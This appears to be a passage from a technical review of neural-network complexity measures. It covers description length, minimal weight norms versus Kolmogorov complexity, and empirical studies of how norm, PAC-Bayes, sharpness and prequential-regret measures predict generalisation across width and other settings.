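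Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for an objective that gradient descent can use and that avoids the main weakness of counting information in the weights, its dependence on an arbitrary choice of prior. They proved that some ways of encoding a transformer's weights are asymptotically optimal. With these encodings, as the transformer gets more layers and a longer input, the shortest total message for any dataset is at most a constant longer than the shortest one that uses a computer program with the same limits on time and memory.

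The proof turns a transformer into a computer. Most of its weights act as a fixed interpreter, and a row of learnable vectors placed before the input holds the program. A program of 500 bits then costs 500 bits plus a constant for the interpreter. The constant doesn't depend on the data, but on a small dataset it could be larger than everything else. (*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a limit theorem of the same kind for a penalty on the weight norm.)

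The version that gradient descent can use calculates the number of bits needed to encode the weights with Hinton and van Camp's bits-back formula. A group of weights shares one prior, a mixture of several Gaussians that training can adjust. Weights take fewer bits to encode when they cluster around a few common values. Shaw and colleagues prove that this version is asymptotically optimal too, provided that all the layers share the same weights.

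Shaw and colleagues tested it on parity, the task of determining whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. Ordinary transformers can learn this for the string lengths they train on but fail on longer strings. They also built a correct solution with a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, and used that solution as a second starting point.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
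|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| From the compiler | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The correct solution is more than 3,000 times shorter under this objective than the one that training found. The objective therefore ranks the two correctly, but standard optimisers starting from random weights don't get close to the correct one. The trained network did little better than guessing on longer strings.

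Shaw and colleagues found a likely reason in a smaller experiment, where the mixture of Gaussians used as the prior collapsed during training into a single broad hump. The good solution needs several narrow humps, which give the weights common values to gather around. The researchers suggest changing the optimiser to prevent the collapse, or looking for a different objective.

For now, gradient descent can use description length only through rough substitutes, such as weight noise and the spectral-entropy penalty, which both worked on modular arithmetic.

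### Results across different widths

Most of these experiments don't compare widths. DeMoss and colleagues used one network size per task. The Pythia models differ in width, but the estimated coefficients aren't comparable between models. Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment doesn't test the effect of width.

Cullen and colleagues did vary the width. In their networks with squared units, the final local learning coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalised. Their formula for addition modulo p with h hidden units is

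κ = ½ h(3p − 1)

The network has 3ph weights, so κ is almost exactly half the weight count. With p = 53 and 1,024 units, κ is 80,896 and half the weight count is 81,408. On this task the coefficient is little more than a count of the weights, so it fails the width test. The minimal norm would do better here, since it can't rise with width for a given function.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the wide networks are not just the narrow solution plus idle units. If they were, the coefficient would stay the same, because the formula counts only distinct units that contribute something. The 100-run experiment used a weight decay of only 0.00001, and stronger regularisation might change the result by merging or removing units.

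Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained networks of four widths, with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, on the clothing photographs. In each network, more training data gave better test accuracy and lower complexity relative to random weights. Complexity fell the furthest in the largest network, to about 5% of its value before training.

The percentages are relative to a random network of the same size, so a wide network at five per cent can have a higher estimated complexity than a narrow one at ten per cent. The estimate is also unreliable for the two widest networks, which have more than about 2.4 million weights. By that size, nearly all of the 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks of bits have appeared, so extra weights mostly add to the counts of blocks already seen.

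The percentages also depend heavily on whether extreme weights are clipped before rounding. When Bakhtiarifard and colleagues clipped the most extreme 0.1% of weights, the median for the most significant plane across 100 pretrained image models was 89% of the random value. When they clipped none, it was 35%.

Shaw and colleagues show theoretically that a transformer can hold a longer program by becoming wider instead of by reading a longer input. In their construction, the width and the number of units both grow in proportion to the program's length, so the number of weights grows with its square. If the program is twice as long, the weights can take up to four times as many bits to describe. Low-rank compression doesn't help, because the rank of the weight matrices also grows with the program. This is only an upper limit from one construction, and a better way of compressing wide layers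 might lower it.

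## When the smallest weight norm matches the shortest program

The minimal norm of a function cannot rise with width, so it is the most promising way to measure complexity by the size of the weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat proves that, for one kind of network, the length of the shortest program for a function nearly determines the function's minimal norm.

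The network is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes its input once through a stack of layers. A looped one runs the same layers again and again until it signals that it has finished, and its working memory grows by one position on each pass. Its weights have fixed precision, meaning that every weight is a multiple of some step Δ, so the smallest non-zero weight has size Δ. For any power p of at least 1, the cost of the weights is

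R = Σ (|wᵢ|/Δ)ᵖ

With p = 2 this is the squared weight norm divided by Δ². A weight of Δ costs 1 and a weight of 2Δ costs 4. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the smallest R with which any such network can compute it is approximately

K / log₂ K

and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K grows. The minimum covers networks of every size, so unused width adds nothing.

### From a network to a short program

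One half of the proof shows that a network with a small norm has a short description. If a network has N non-zero weights, deleting every unit with no incoming weights leaves at most N units, because each remaining unit has at least one incoming weight. Each weight matrix then has at most N rows and N columns.

A program can now list the weights. It states how many non-zero weights each row contains, which takes a few bits per weight overall. For each weight it then gives the column, which takes log₂ N bits. Finally it writes the value as a run of marks, three for a weight of 3Δ, and the marks add up to at most R. The rest of the program is a transformer simulator, whose length is the same for every network. Since N is at most R,

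K ≤ R log₂ R + constant · R

and R must therefore be at least about K / log₂ K. Deleting the idle units keeps width out of the formula. Otherwise the address of each weight would get longer as the network got wider.

### From a program to a small network

The other half stores a program in the positions of the non-zero weights. A 4 × 4 matrix with two non-zero entries has 120 possible patterns, enough to store 6 bits, or 3 bits per weight. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with a single non-zero entry has about a million patterns, so that one weight stores 20 bits. Sparser matrices store more bits per weight, and the weights can all have the smallest size. This is why the value of p doesn't matter in the limit.

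Musat gives the network two pointers for reading the matrix, one for the current row and one for the current column. On each pass through the loop, the network reads one entry, writes it into working memory and advances the column pointer. For a matrix with b columns, this reading mechanism needs at most 11b + 10 extra weights. A fixed block of weights that simulates a general-purpose computer then decodes the stored program and runs it.

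For a program of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, the limiting formula gives 2²⁰/20, or roughly 52,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size. Musat's construction uses far more at this length, with about 387,000 non-zero entries in a 2,622 × 2,622 matrix and up to 29,000 weights for the reader. A matrix about 4,500 wide would reduce the total to about 168,000. Ignoring its smaller terms, the listing argument gives a minimum of 65,536 weights, because 65,536 × 16 = 2²⁰.

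The construction approaches the limit slowly. For a one-gigabyte program it stores 2.6 times as many weights as the limiting formula predicts, and for a program of 2¹⁰⁰ bits still 1.4 times as many. It also runs slowly, since the million-bit network reads one entry per pass and needs 6.9 million passes just to load its program. Neither the norm nor Kolmogorov complexity penalizes running time.

### Why the weights need a smallest size

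The listing argument works because every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the squared norm, so the norm limits how many there can be. If the smallest non-zero weight has size Δ = 0.1 instead, a network with a squared norm of 50 has at most 5,000 non-zero weights. With Δ = 0.001, the same norm allows 50 million. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, so a non-zero weight could add as little as 10⁻⁷⁶ to the squared norm, which makes the limit too large to be useful.

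Weights that can take any value can store information in their digits. This is the objection to L2 described earlier, and *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) also raises it against L1. Abudy and colleagues give a clear example from their gradient-descent runs. On the task of matching a run of a's with equally many b's, the perfect network has a sum of squared weights of 718.73 and takes 274 bits to describe. After training with an L2 penalty, the sum fell 1.5% to 707.86, while the description grew about twentyfold to 5,610 bits.

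Even with fixed precision, a small Δ makes the limiting formula inaccurate at realistic sizes. Most of the weights in Musat's reader have size 1, and with Δ = 0.1 each of them adds as much to the squared norm as a hundred of the smallest weights. In the million-bit network, the stored program adds about 3,900 to the squared norm and the reader about 23,600, while the limiting formula predicts a total of 524. The reader's share drops below half only for programs longer than about 2⁸⁰⁰ bits. A better reader might add much less, but for now the theorem gives no useful estimate of the minimal norm for programs of practical length.

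Weight noise like that in DeMoss and colleagues' regulariser might take the place of the missing step, because a weight far below the noise level carries almost no information. This extension is plausible, but Musat's proof doesn't cover it.

### Norm minimisation as compression

Musat also works out how strong the penalty should be if the aim is the shortest total message, made up of the function's program and the corrections to its predictions. Minimising the training loss in bits plus a penalty on the weights gets within a factor of that shortest length, and the factor approaches 1 as the tasks become more complex. The penalty per unit of R has to be about log₂ of the shortest total length, so a length of 2²⁰ bits calls for 20 bits per unit. A rough estimate of the length is enough, since one four times too high would raise this penalty by only 10%.

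The listing argument also gives a guarantee on new data. For a network that fits all m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ and with Δ = 1,

error on new data < (R log₂ R + constant · R + ln(1/δ)) / m

With R = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the leading term is 20 percentage points, regardless of the network's width. The constant could add a good deal more.

### Trained networks, loops and random weights

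Musat notes that the main results concern only the global optimum, not training. This is a serious gap, since standard optimisers missed the short solution in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment. An L2 penalty has no obvious advantage there, because a good objective helps only if training can minimise it.

The theorem also requires a looped network, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't carry out a computation that takes more steps than those layers allow, even if a very short program describes it. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped networks that can run any program. The listing argument also applies to networks without a loop, but the storage construction does not.

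An L2 penalty corresponds to assuming that the weights come from a Gaussian distribution, while the ideal preference for short programs gives a function a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ. Musat proves a partial negative result on whether drawing the weights of a very wide network at random produces functions with roughly those probabilities. The result covers any distribution that draws the weights independently, including a Gaussian rounded to multiples of Δ.

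As the network grows, the average number of non-zero weights either increases without limit, in which case the chance of drawing a network with a small norm vanishes, or stays finite, in which case almost every network produces no output. To produce output, a network needs a unit with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. With ten non-zero weights scattered among a million, the chance of having such a unit is at most 0.02%. Musat leaves open whether the networks with large norms still favour simple functions.

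### Residual networks and circuit size

Most networks in use have no loop, so circuit size is a better comparison for them than program length. A binary circuit combines AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Circuit size differs from program length mainly when a short program runs for a long time, because a circuit needs separate gates for each step.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to the weights of ResNets, in which each layer adds its output to its input. A circuit can only approximate a function with real-valued outputs, and it needs more gates as the allowed error ε shrinks. Jacot studies functions for which the number of gates grows like ε^(−γ), with γ above 2. For γ = 3, halving the error takes eight times as many gates.

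The threshold of 2 comes from random sampling, where halving the error takes four times as many samples. When the functions are harder to approximate than that, one can approximate a sum of many functions by sampling its terms, and the sampling adds little computation by comparison. A mixture of functions is then about as easy to compute as the functions in it, however many there are. The set of functions of a given difficulty is therefore roughly convex, meaning that it contains the mixtures of its members, and convex problems are usually easier to optimise because they have no bad local minima.

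In its simplest form, Jacot's measure multiplies the absolute value of each weight by how strongly the output responds to that weight, and adds up the products to get a total T. One can randomly delete connections, keeping important ones with higher probability, and rescale those that remain. About T²/ε² connections are enough for an error of ε. With T = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whatever the size of the original network. This argument is a heuristic, and the full proof uses a more complicated version of the measure.

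In the other direction, a ResNet can imitate a circuit by taking the minimum of two values for AND, the maximum for OR and the negative for NOT. But converting a circuit to a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so a circuit of 1,000 gates could end up with a million. The measure also limits how abruptly the output can change, while circuit size does not. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs very few gates, but a ResNet with a finite value of the measure can't reproduce the jump.

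This supports a weighted norm, not the ordinary L2 norm. Jacot chose the weighted norm because the minimal L2 norm of deep fully connected networks reflects a kind of rank instead of the size of a computation. Rescaling a hidden unit changes the raw L2 norm, and splitting a unit into identical copies changes the dropout penalty, but neither changes the simple form T.

### Two-layer networks and logical formulas

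Weight norm can match complexity exactly in a small enough setting. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks whose weights could take only a few values, trained on functions that take a list of bits and return one bit. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the work in detail.

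Any such function has a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which joins groups of conditions with OR. For two bits, the formula

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)

is true when exactly one of them is 1. It mentions a bit four times, so its length is 4. In the network, each hidden unit handles one group. Its incoming weight is 1 for a bit that must be 1, −1 for a bit that must be 0, and 0 for a bit the group ignores. The output unit checks whether any group holds. The squared norm of the first layer counts the weights of 1 and −1, so it equals the length of the formula. The smallest squared norm with which the first layer can compute a function is therefore the length of its shortest DNF.

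However, the shortest DNF can be much longer than the shortest program. Parity on k bits needs a DNF of length k · 2^(k−1), which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven. No function of seven bits needs a longer one. A program, or a looped network, can read the bits one at a time and track whether the number of ones so far is odd. Parity is therefore as complex as possible for this two-layer network but very simple for a looped one. The minimal norm measures complexity relative to an architecture, and it comes close to Kolmogorov complexity only when the architecture can run any program.

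Mingard tested whether weight decay finds the short formulas by training networks with 128 hidden units on functions of seven bits, using 16 to 96 of the 128 possible inputs. Training made random changes to the weights and accepted or rejected them based on the loss and the norm. Weight decay improved test accuracy on parities of one to four bits, and on four-bit parity the network found the shortest formula exactly. The network's accuracy came close to that of an exhaustive search for the shortest formula that fits the training data. Weight decay did not help on longer parities, and on seven-bit parity more data lowered test accuracy.

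The networks are tiny and weren't trained by gradient descent, although a greedy method designed to resemble it gave similar results. But the experiment shows that penalising the norm can reach the function's minimal norm in practice, at least when that norm is small.

Random weights favour simple functions in these small networks. In 100 million random draws of a network with four input bits, functions with short formulas appeared far more often than most others. But parities were much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length, so a function's minimal norm does not fully determine how often it appears under random weights.

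### Minimal norms and measured norms

The growth of measured weight norms with width is consistent with these results, which concern the smallest norm needed to compute a function rather than the norm that training happens to produce. For any trained network with fixed precision, the listing argument shows that a small measured norm implies a short program for the function. A large norm doesn't imply that the shortest program is long, because another network might compute the same function with a much smaller norm.

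For a CIFAR-10 network with 4,096 hidden units, the random starting weights alone give the hidden layer an expected squared norm of 8,192. If Δ = 0.01, then R is about 82 million and the limit on K is over 2 billion bits. Memorising random labels for all 50,000 training images takes only about 166,000 bits, so this limit can't distinguish a network that learned the patterns from one that memorised the labels.

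Mingard's parity experiments show the same problem on a small scale. In these networks, the minimal norm equals the length of the shortest formula by construction. That length grows from 1 for one-bit parity to 448 for seven-bit parity, but networks trained without weight decay had high norms that were almost the same for every parity. With decay, the norm for one-bit parity was far lower, so the measured norm began to reflect formula length only when training penalised the norm.

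## Tests of norm and information measures against generalisation

A direct way to test a complexity measure is to train many ordinary networks, calculate the measure for each, and see whether networks with lower values have smaller generalisation gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) did this for about 40 measures and more than 10,000 convolutional networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

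### Ranking networks by their measures

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three options for each of seven settings: width, depth, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout rate and optimiser. The rest of their networks came from repeating the experiment and from training on SVHN. They stopped each run at a cross-entropy of 0.01, because otherwise differences in how closely the networks fitted the training data could have predicted the generalisation gap on their own. Every network had batch normalisation, and before measuring anything they merged each normalisation layer into the weights before it, so their norms describe the weights that the finished network effectively uses.

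They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts +1 for each pair of networks where the one with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, counts −1 where it has the smaller gap, and averages over all pairs. A score of 1 means that the measure orders every pair correctly, 0 is no better than guessing, and 0.2 means that it orders 60% of the pairs correctly.

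A measure can score well this way by tracking a single setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that detects depth perfectly but is otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting. For width, they compared three networks identical except in width, then averaged the scores over all combinations of the other settings. The depth-detecting measure averages only 0.11 across the seven single-setting scores.

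| Measure | All pairs | Average of the seven settings | Width only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.171 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.170 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.166 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.240 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.178 |
| PAC-Bayes, equal noise on every weight | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.086 |
| Random noise, proportional to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.195 |
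| Sharpness, proportional to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.269 |

The last three rows depend on how much the weights can change before the training error reaches 10%. The PAC-Bayes measure is essentially the weight norm divided by the amount of random noise that brings the error to that level. This is Hinton and van Camp's Gaussian code length with a prior as wide as the noise, so it also estimates the information in the weights. The next row uses only the amount of noise, and makes the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's size, as Achille and Soatto did. Sharpness uses the most harmful change to the weights instead of a random one.

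In the width column, the wider network had the smaller generalisation gap in about 59% of pairs, so a measure that always fell with width would score 0.171. A measure that always rose with width, such as the number of weights, would score −0.171. The weight norm scored almost the same as the number of weights, so it probably rose with width nearly every time, even though two thirds of the networks were trained with weight decay. The path norm scored barely above 0.171. Only the noise and sharpness measures scored clearly higher, sharpness by the larger margin.

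On SVHN the generalisation gap hardly changed with width. A measure that always fell with width would have scored 0.048 there, while the weight norm scored −0.040 and sharpness 0.268.

The width test is weak, though. The networks had 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer, a fourfold range, whereas the widths of the two-layer networks in Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) varied about 4,000-fold. The differences in generalisation gap were also small. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points, even this ranking scored only 0.36 on width.

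### Changing weight decay and dropout

In the same experiment, more weight decay gave a smaller generalisation gap in about 87% of pairs. The final weight norm ordered only about 56% of those pairs correctly, so it was a poor guide to how much weight decay helped.

Rescaling may explain much of the weight norm's poor performance. When only weight decay varied, the weight norm scored 0.124, while the product of the layers' norms, which doesn't change under rescaling between layers, scored 0.731. When only width varied, the product scored −0.101, so correcting for the scale of whole layers didn't solve the problem with width.

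More dropout gave a smaller generalisation gap in about 98% of pairs, but the weight norm ranked only about 24% of the pairs correctly, because it usually rose as dropout narrowed the gap. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropout may be partly responsible for this rise. Distance from initialisation did worse, ranking about 8% correctly.

They also tested how much information each measure gave about the generalisation gap when up to two of the settings were already known, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight norm scored 0.004, the path norm 0.024 and sharpness 0.054. As a baseline, the true gap with five percentage points of noise added scored 0.050.

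### Why averages can hide failures

A measure can have a low average error and still fail to explain why width helps. For example, if it correctly predicts the effects of nine kinds of change to a network but always mispredicts the effect of the tenth, widening, its average error is only 10%.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore tested how measures of generalisation perform in the worst case in their 2020 paper, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They trained networks without weight decay or dropout, using 1,000 combinations of settings and 10 random seeds for each. The combinations covered five widths, five depths, five learning rates, four training set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). For each pair of combinations that differed in only one setting, they compared all 100 pairs of runs and recorded how often each of 24 measures wrongly predicted which run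 would generalise better.

Every measure was always wrong for at least one change of setting. This is a harsh standard, since a measure can fail it on a single odd case among thousands. The results for separate settings are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some products of norms rose with it. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. All the measures had difficulty with changes in depth and width, though some PAC-Bayes measures were right in many of the comparisons.

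The width results also rest on little data. Dziugaite and colleagues estimated each generalisation gap from 10,000 test images, so small differences could be due to chance. They discarded differences below about two percentage points, which left only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons. Width ranged only from 200 to 400 filters per layer, and even the narrowest networks had far more weights than they needed. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such noise. On CIFAR-10, both studies found that most measures did badly on average when width varied, while the path norm and a PAC-Bayes measure with proportional noise did better.

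Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a norm can predict the generalisation gap without causing it. In a linear classifier, a training rule that always picks the smallest norm makes the norm depend on the data, so the norm can be informative. Rescaling the weights after training can break this link without changing the predictions.

### What later work has found

More recent experiments have mostly found further failures. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of clothing, changed one training setting at a time, and measured the path norm as they added training data. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and went both up and down. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and fell by four orders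 of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three set-ups. This is a serious problem for norm measures generally, because the path norm was the most successful norm in the 2019 table.

Zhang and Louis also prove that, if a network's function doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching schedule of decay. The weights can be orders of magnitude larger in the second run, which supports van Laarhoven's point that the norm means little in such networks.

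The PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise was much less sensitive to the optimiser and learning rate. But it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, the clothing photographs and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. Another PAC-Bayes bound ranked the three datasets correctly and rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis randomised more labels. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, and the negative logarithm of that probability works like a code length. They calculate the probability with a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network with random weights, so the bound can't measure how weight decay, dropout or extra width affects a trained network.

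Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. The 2019 study combined the weight norm and the tolerated noise into one number using a fixed formula, which scored 0.360, or 0.398 with the worst-case version. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the formula lost information, so they kept sharpness and complexity as two separate numbers. They looked only at pairs of networks where one was lower on both, and counted a pair as a contradiction if that network had the larger generalisation gap.

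This worked well across a broad range of settings when the two numbers were chosen suitably. The weight norm could be an effective second number in some settings, such as stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, which fits the earlier argument that an L2 penalty removes the freedom to rescale the weights. A more reliable choice was the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of examples, which depends only on the function the network computes. But Cheng and colleagues mostly compared networks with the same architecture, so their results don't isolate the effect of width.

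A measure's success can also depend on how wide the networks are. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a formula from 1976 that estimates the gap from

Tr(H⁻¹C)

where H describes the curvature of the loss around the trained weights and C describes how much the gradients vary between examples. In the simplest case, each direction in weight space adds its gradient variance divided by its curvature. A variance of 0.5 and a curvature of 2 count as a quarter of a weight. If the model can represent the true process exactly, the total is the number of weights.

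They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets. The formula tracked the generalisation gap for networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its features hardly change during training. The correlation disappeared outside this regime. Their theory predicts this, because the formula assumes a single best setting of the weights.

### Limiting the norms during training

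The studies above mostly look for correlations. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, intervened instead, and their results are the best evidence here in favour of norms. They trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on three datasets. In some runs they limited how much each layer could amplify a change in its input and how far its weights could move from their starting values, moving the weights back within these limits after every 15 training steps. For each dataset, the table shows the tightest limits that didn't increase the test error.

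They calculated two upper bounds on capacity, meaning how well the family of allowed networks could fit random labels. One bound depends mainly on the norms, and the other mainly on the number of weights, with the norms inside a logarithm.

| Dataset | Limits | Norm-based capacity | Count-based capacity | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 880 | 0% | 24% | 24 points |
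| CIFAR-100 | no | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 930 | 0% | 54% | 54 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | no | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 | 0% | 62% | 62 points |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 780 | 6% | 21% | 15 points |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 790 | 36% | 52% | 16 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | yes | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 890 | 41% | 62% | 21 points |

The norm-based capacity ranks all six cases in the same order as the gap. Graf and colleagues say the count-based version fails to capture the pattern. Its values change much less, but it gets the order right except for one near-tie (880 against 890), so the ordering alone is weak evidence for preferring norms.

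The effect of the limits is more convincing. On Tiny ImageNet, they reduced norm-based capacity by a factor of about 50,000 without any loss of test accuracy. Ordinary training had therefore produced norms far larger than the task required, so the measured norm was well above the minimal one.

There are two reasons for caution. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the generalisation gap shrank almost entirely because training error rose, while test error fell by two points or not at all. Even the smallest norm-based capacity is above 100 million, but it would have to be below 1 to guarantee anything.

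### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues use the prequential (predictive sequential) regret instead of measuring the weights. The regret is the extra loss from predicting each block of labels with a network trained only on the earlier blocks, compared with the final network's loss on all the labels.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used random subsets of 15,000 images and up to 40 blocks. No trained network was available to predict the 100 labels in the first block, so each took log₂ 10 bits, for a total of 332 bits. The 540 networks covered three depths, three weight decay settings and three batch sizes, with 20 runs of each combination. The table shows the correlation of three measures with the gap in loss and the gap in error rate. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line.

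| Measure | Pearson, loss | Pearson, error | Kendall, loss | Kendall, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Direct estimate of the information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Information in the weights plus information in the activations | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

They trained 99 networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, varying depth, weight decay and dropout one at a time. The Pearson correlations were again about 0.9 or higher.

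### Why two information measures disagree

Both the regret and the direct estimate are supposed to reflect how much the weights have absorbed from the training data, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.08 is striking. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the estimation method. The direct estimate comes from Kawaguchi and colleagues, who had earlier fitted a Gaussian distribution to the weights of networks trained on different subsets of the data, which is hard to do well with so many weights. This explanation is plausible, but there are others.

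The regret is closely related to the gap by construction. The regret per label is the average loss on images that the network hadn't yet trained on, minus the final training loss, and the gap in loss is the test loss minus the same training loss. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the network predicts about half of the labels after training on at least 44% of the data. The regret is therefore something like cross-validation, so a high correlation with the gap isn't surprising. It may be a very practical predictor, but we can learn little from its success about the information in the weights.

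The paper's theorem supports the same conclusion. The average regret has to cover both the description length of the weights and a second term, which measures how far the block-by-block predictions fall short of the true process behind the labels. Slow learning from small amounts of data can raise the regret through this second term.

The direct estimate also includes anything the weights reveal about the images, whereas the regret treats the images as known and counts only information about the labels. The correlations for the two measures come from separately trained networks, because Yang and colleagues copied the figures for the direct estimate from the earlier paper, whose settings they had matched.

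### Exclusions and conditions

The CIFAR-10 correlations cover only networks with a training accuracy above 85%, a filter that Yang and colleagues adopted from Kawaguchi and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, three small networks with very strong weight decay and training accuracy below 25% had a negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. Yang and colleagues regard these networks as outside the scope of the theory.

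The theorem also requires the trained network to give the correct set of training labels at least as high a probability as an observer would who knew the images, the training procedure and the final weights, but not the labels. This condition fails when the network fits its training data badly, or when it memorises so strongly that the observer could infer the labels from its weights. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover networks that have memorised random labels.

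Suppose a network gives each of 50,000 correct labels a probability of 0.99. The whole set then has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰², so at least about 10²¹⁸ equally likely sets of labels must remain possible for an observer who knows the weights. Yang and colleagues argue that this is typical because many sets of labels lead to the same weights, but they can't check it directly. Such overlap seems doubtful for exact weights, since changing one label will normally change at least their last few digits. It's more believable if the weights are rounded coarsely.

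The paper's guarantee on test error doesn't help either, because it relies on a message that must specify which examples are in the training set, and this takes a very large number of bits. Even with zero regret and no training errors, the guarantee allows every test label to be wrong.

### Studies that varied width

The two large studies from 2019 and 2020 come closest to a direct comparison, because they varied the width and calculated both the weight norm and PAC-Bayes measures. When only width varied in the 2019 study, the weight norm scored −0.170. The PAC-Bayes code length scored −0.086 with equal noise on every weight and 0.186 with noise proportional to each weight. This is some evidence that an information measure predicts generalisation across widths better than the norm does, provided that its noise scales with each weight. But a measure that always falls with width scored almost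 as high, at 0.171.

Yang and colleagues varied depth but not width, and didn't include a norm among their baselines. Graf and colleagues used a single architecture. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that changes only the width and compares the weight norm with the information in the weights. Such a study would need to vary the width by much more than a factor of four, and use enough weight decay to remove the starting weights.
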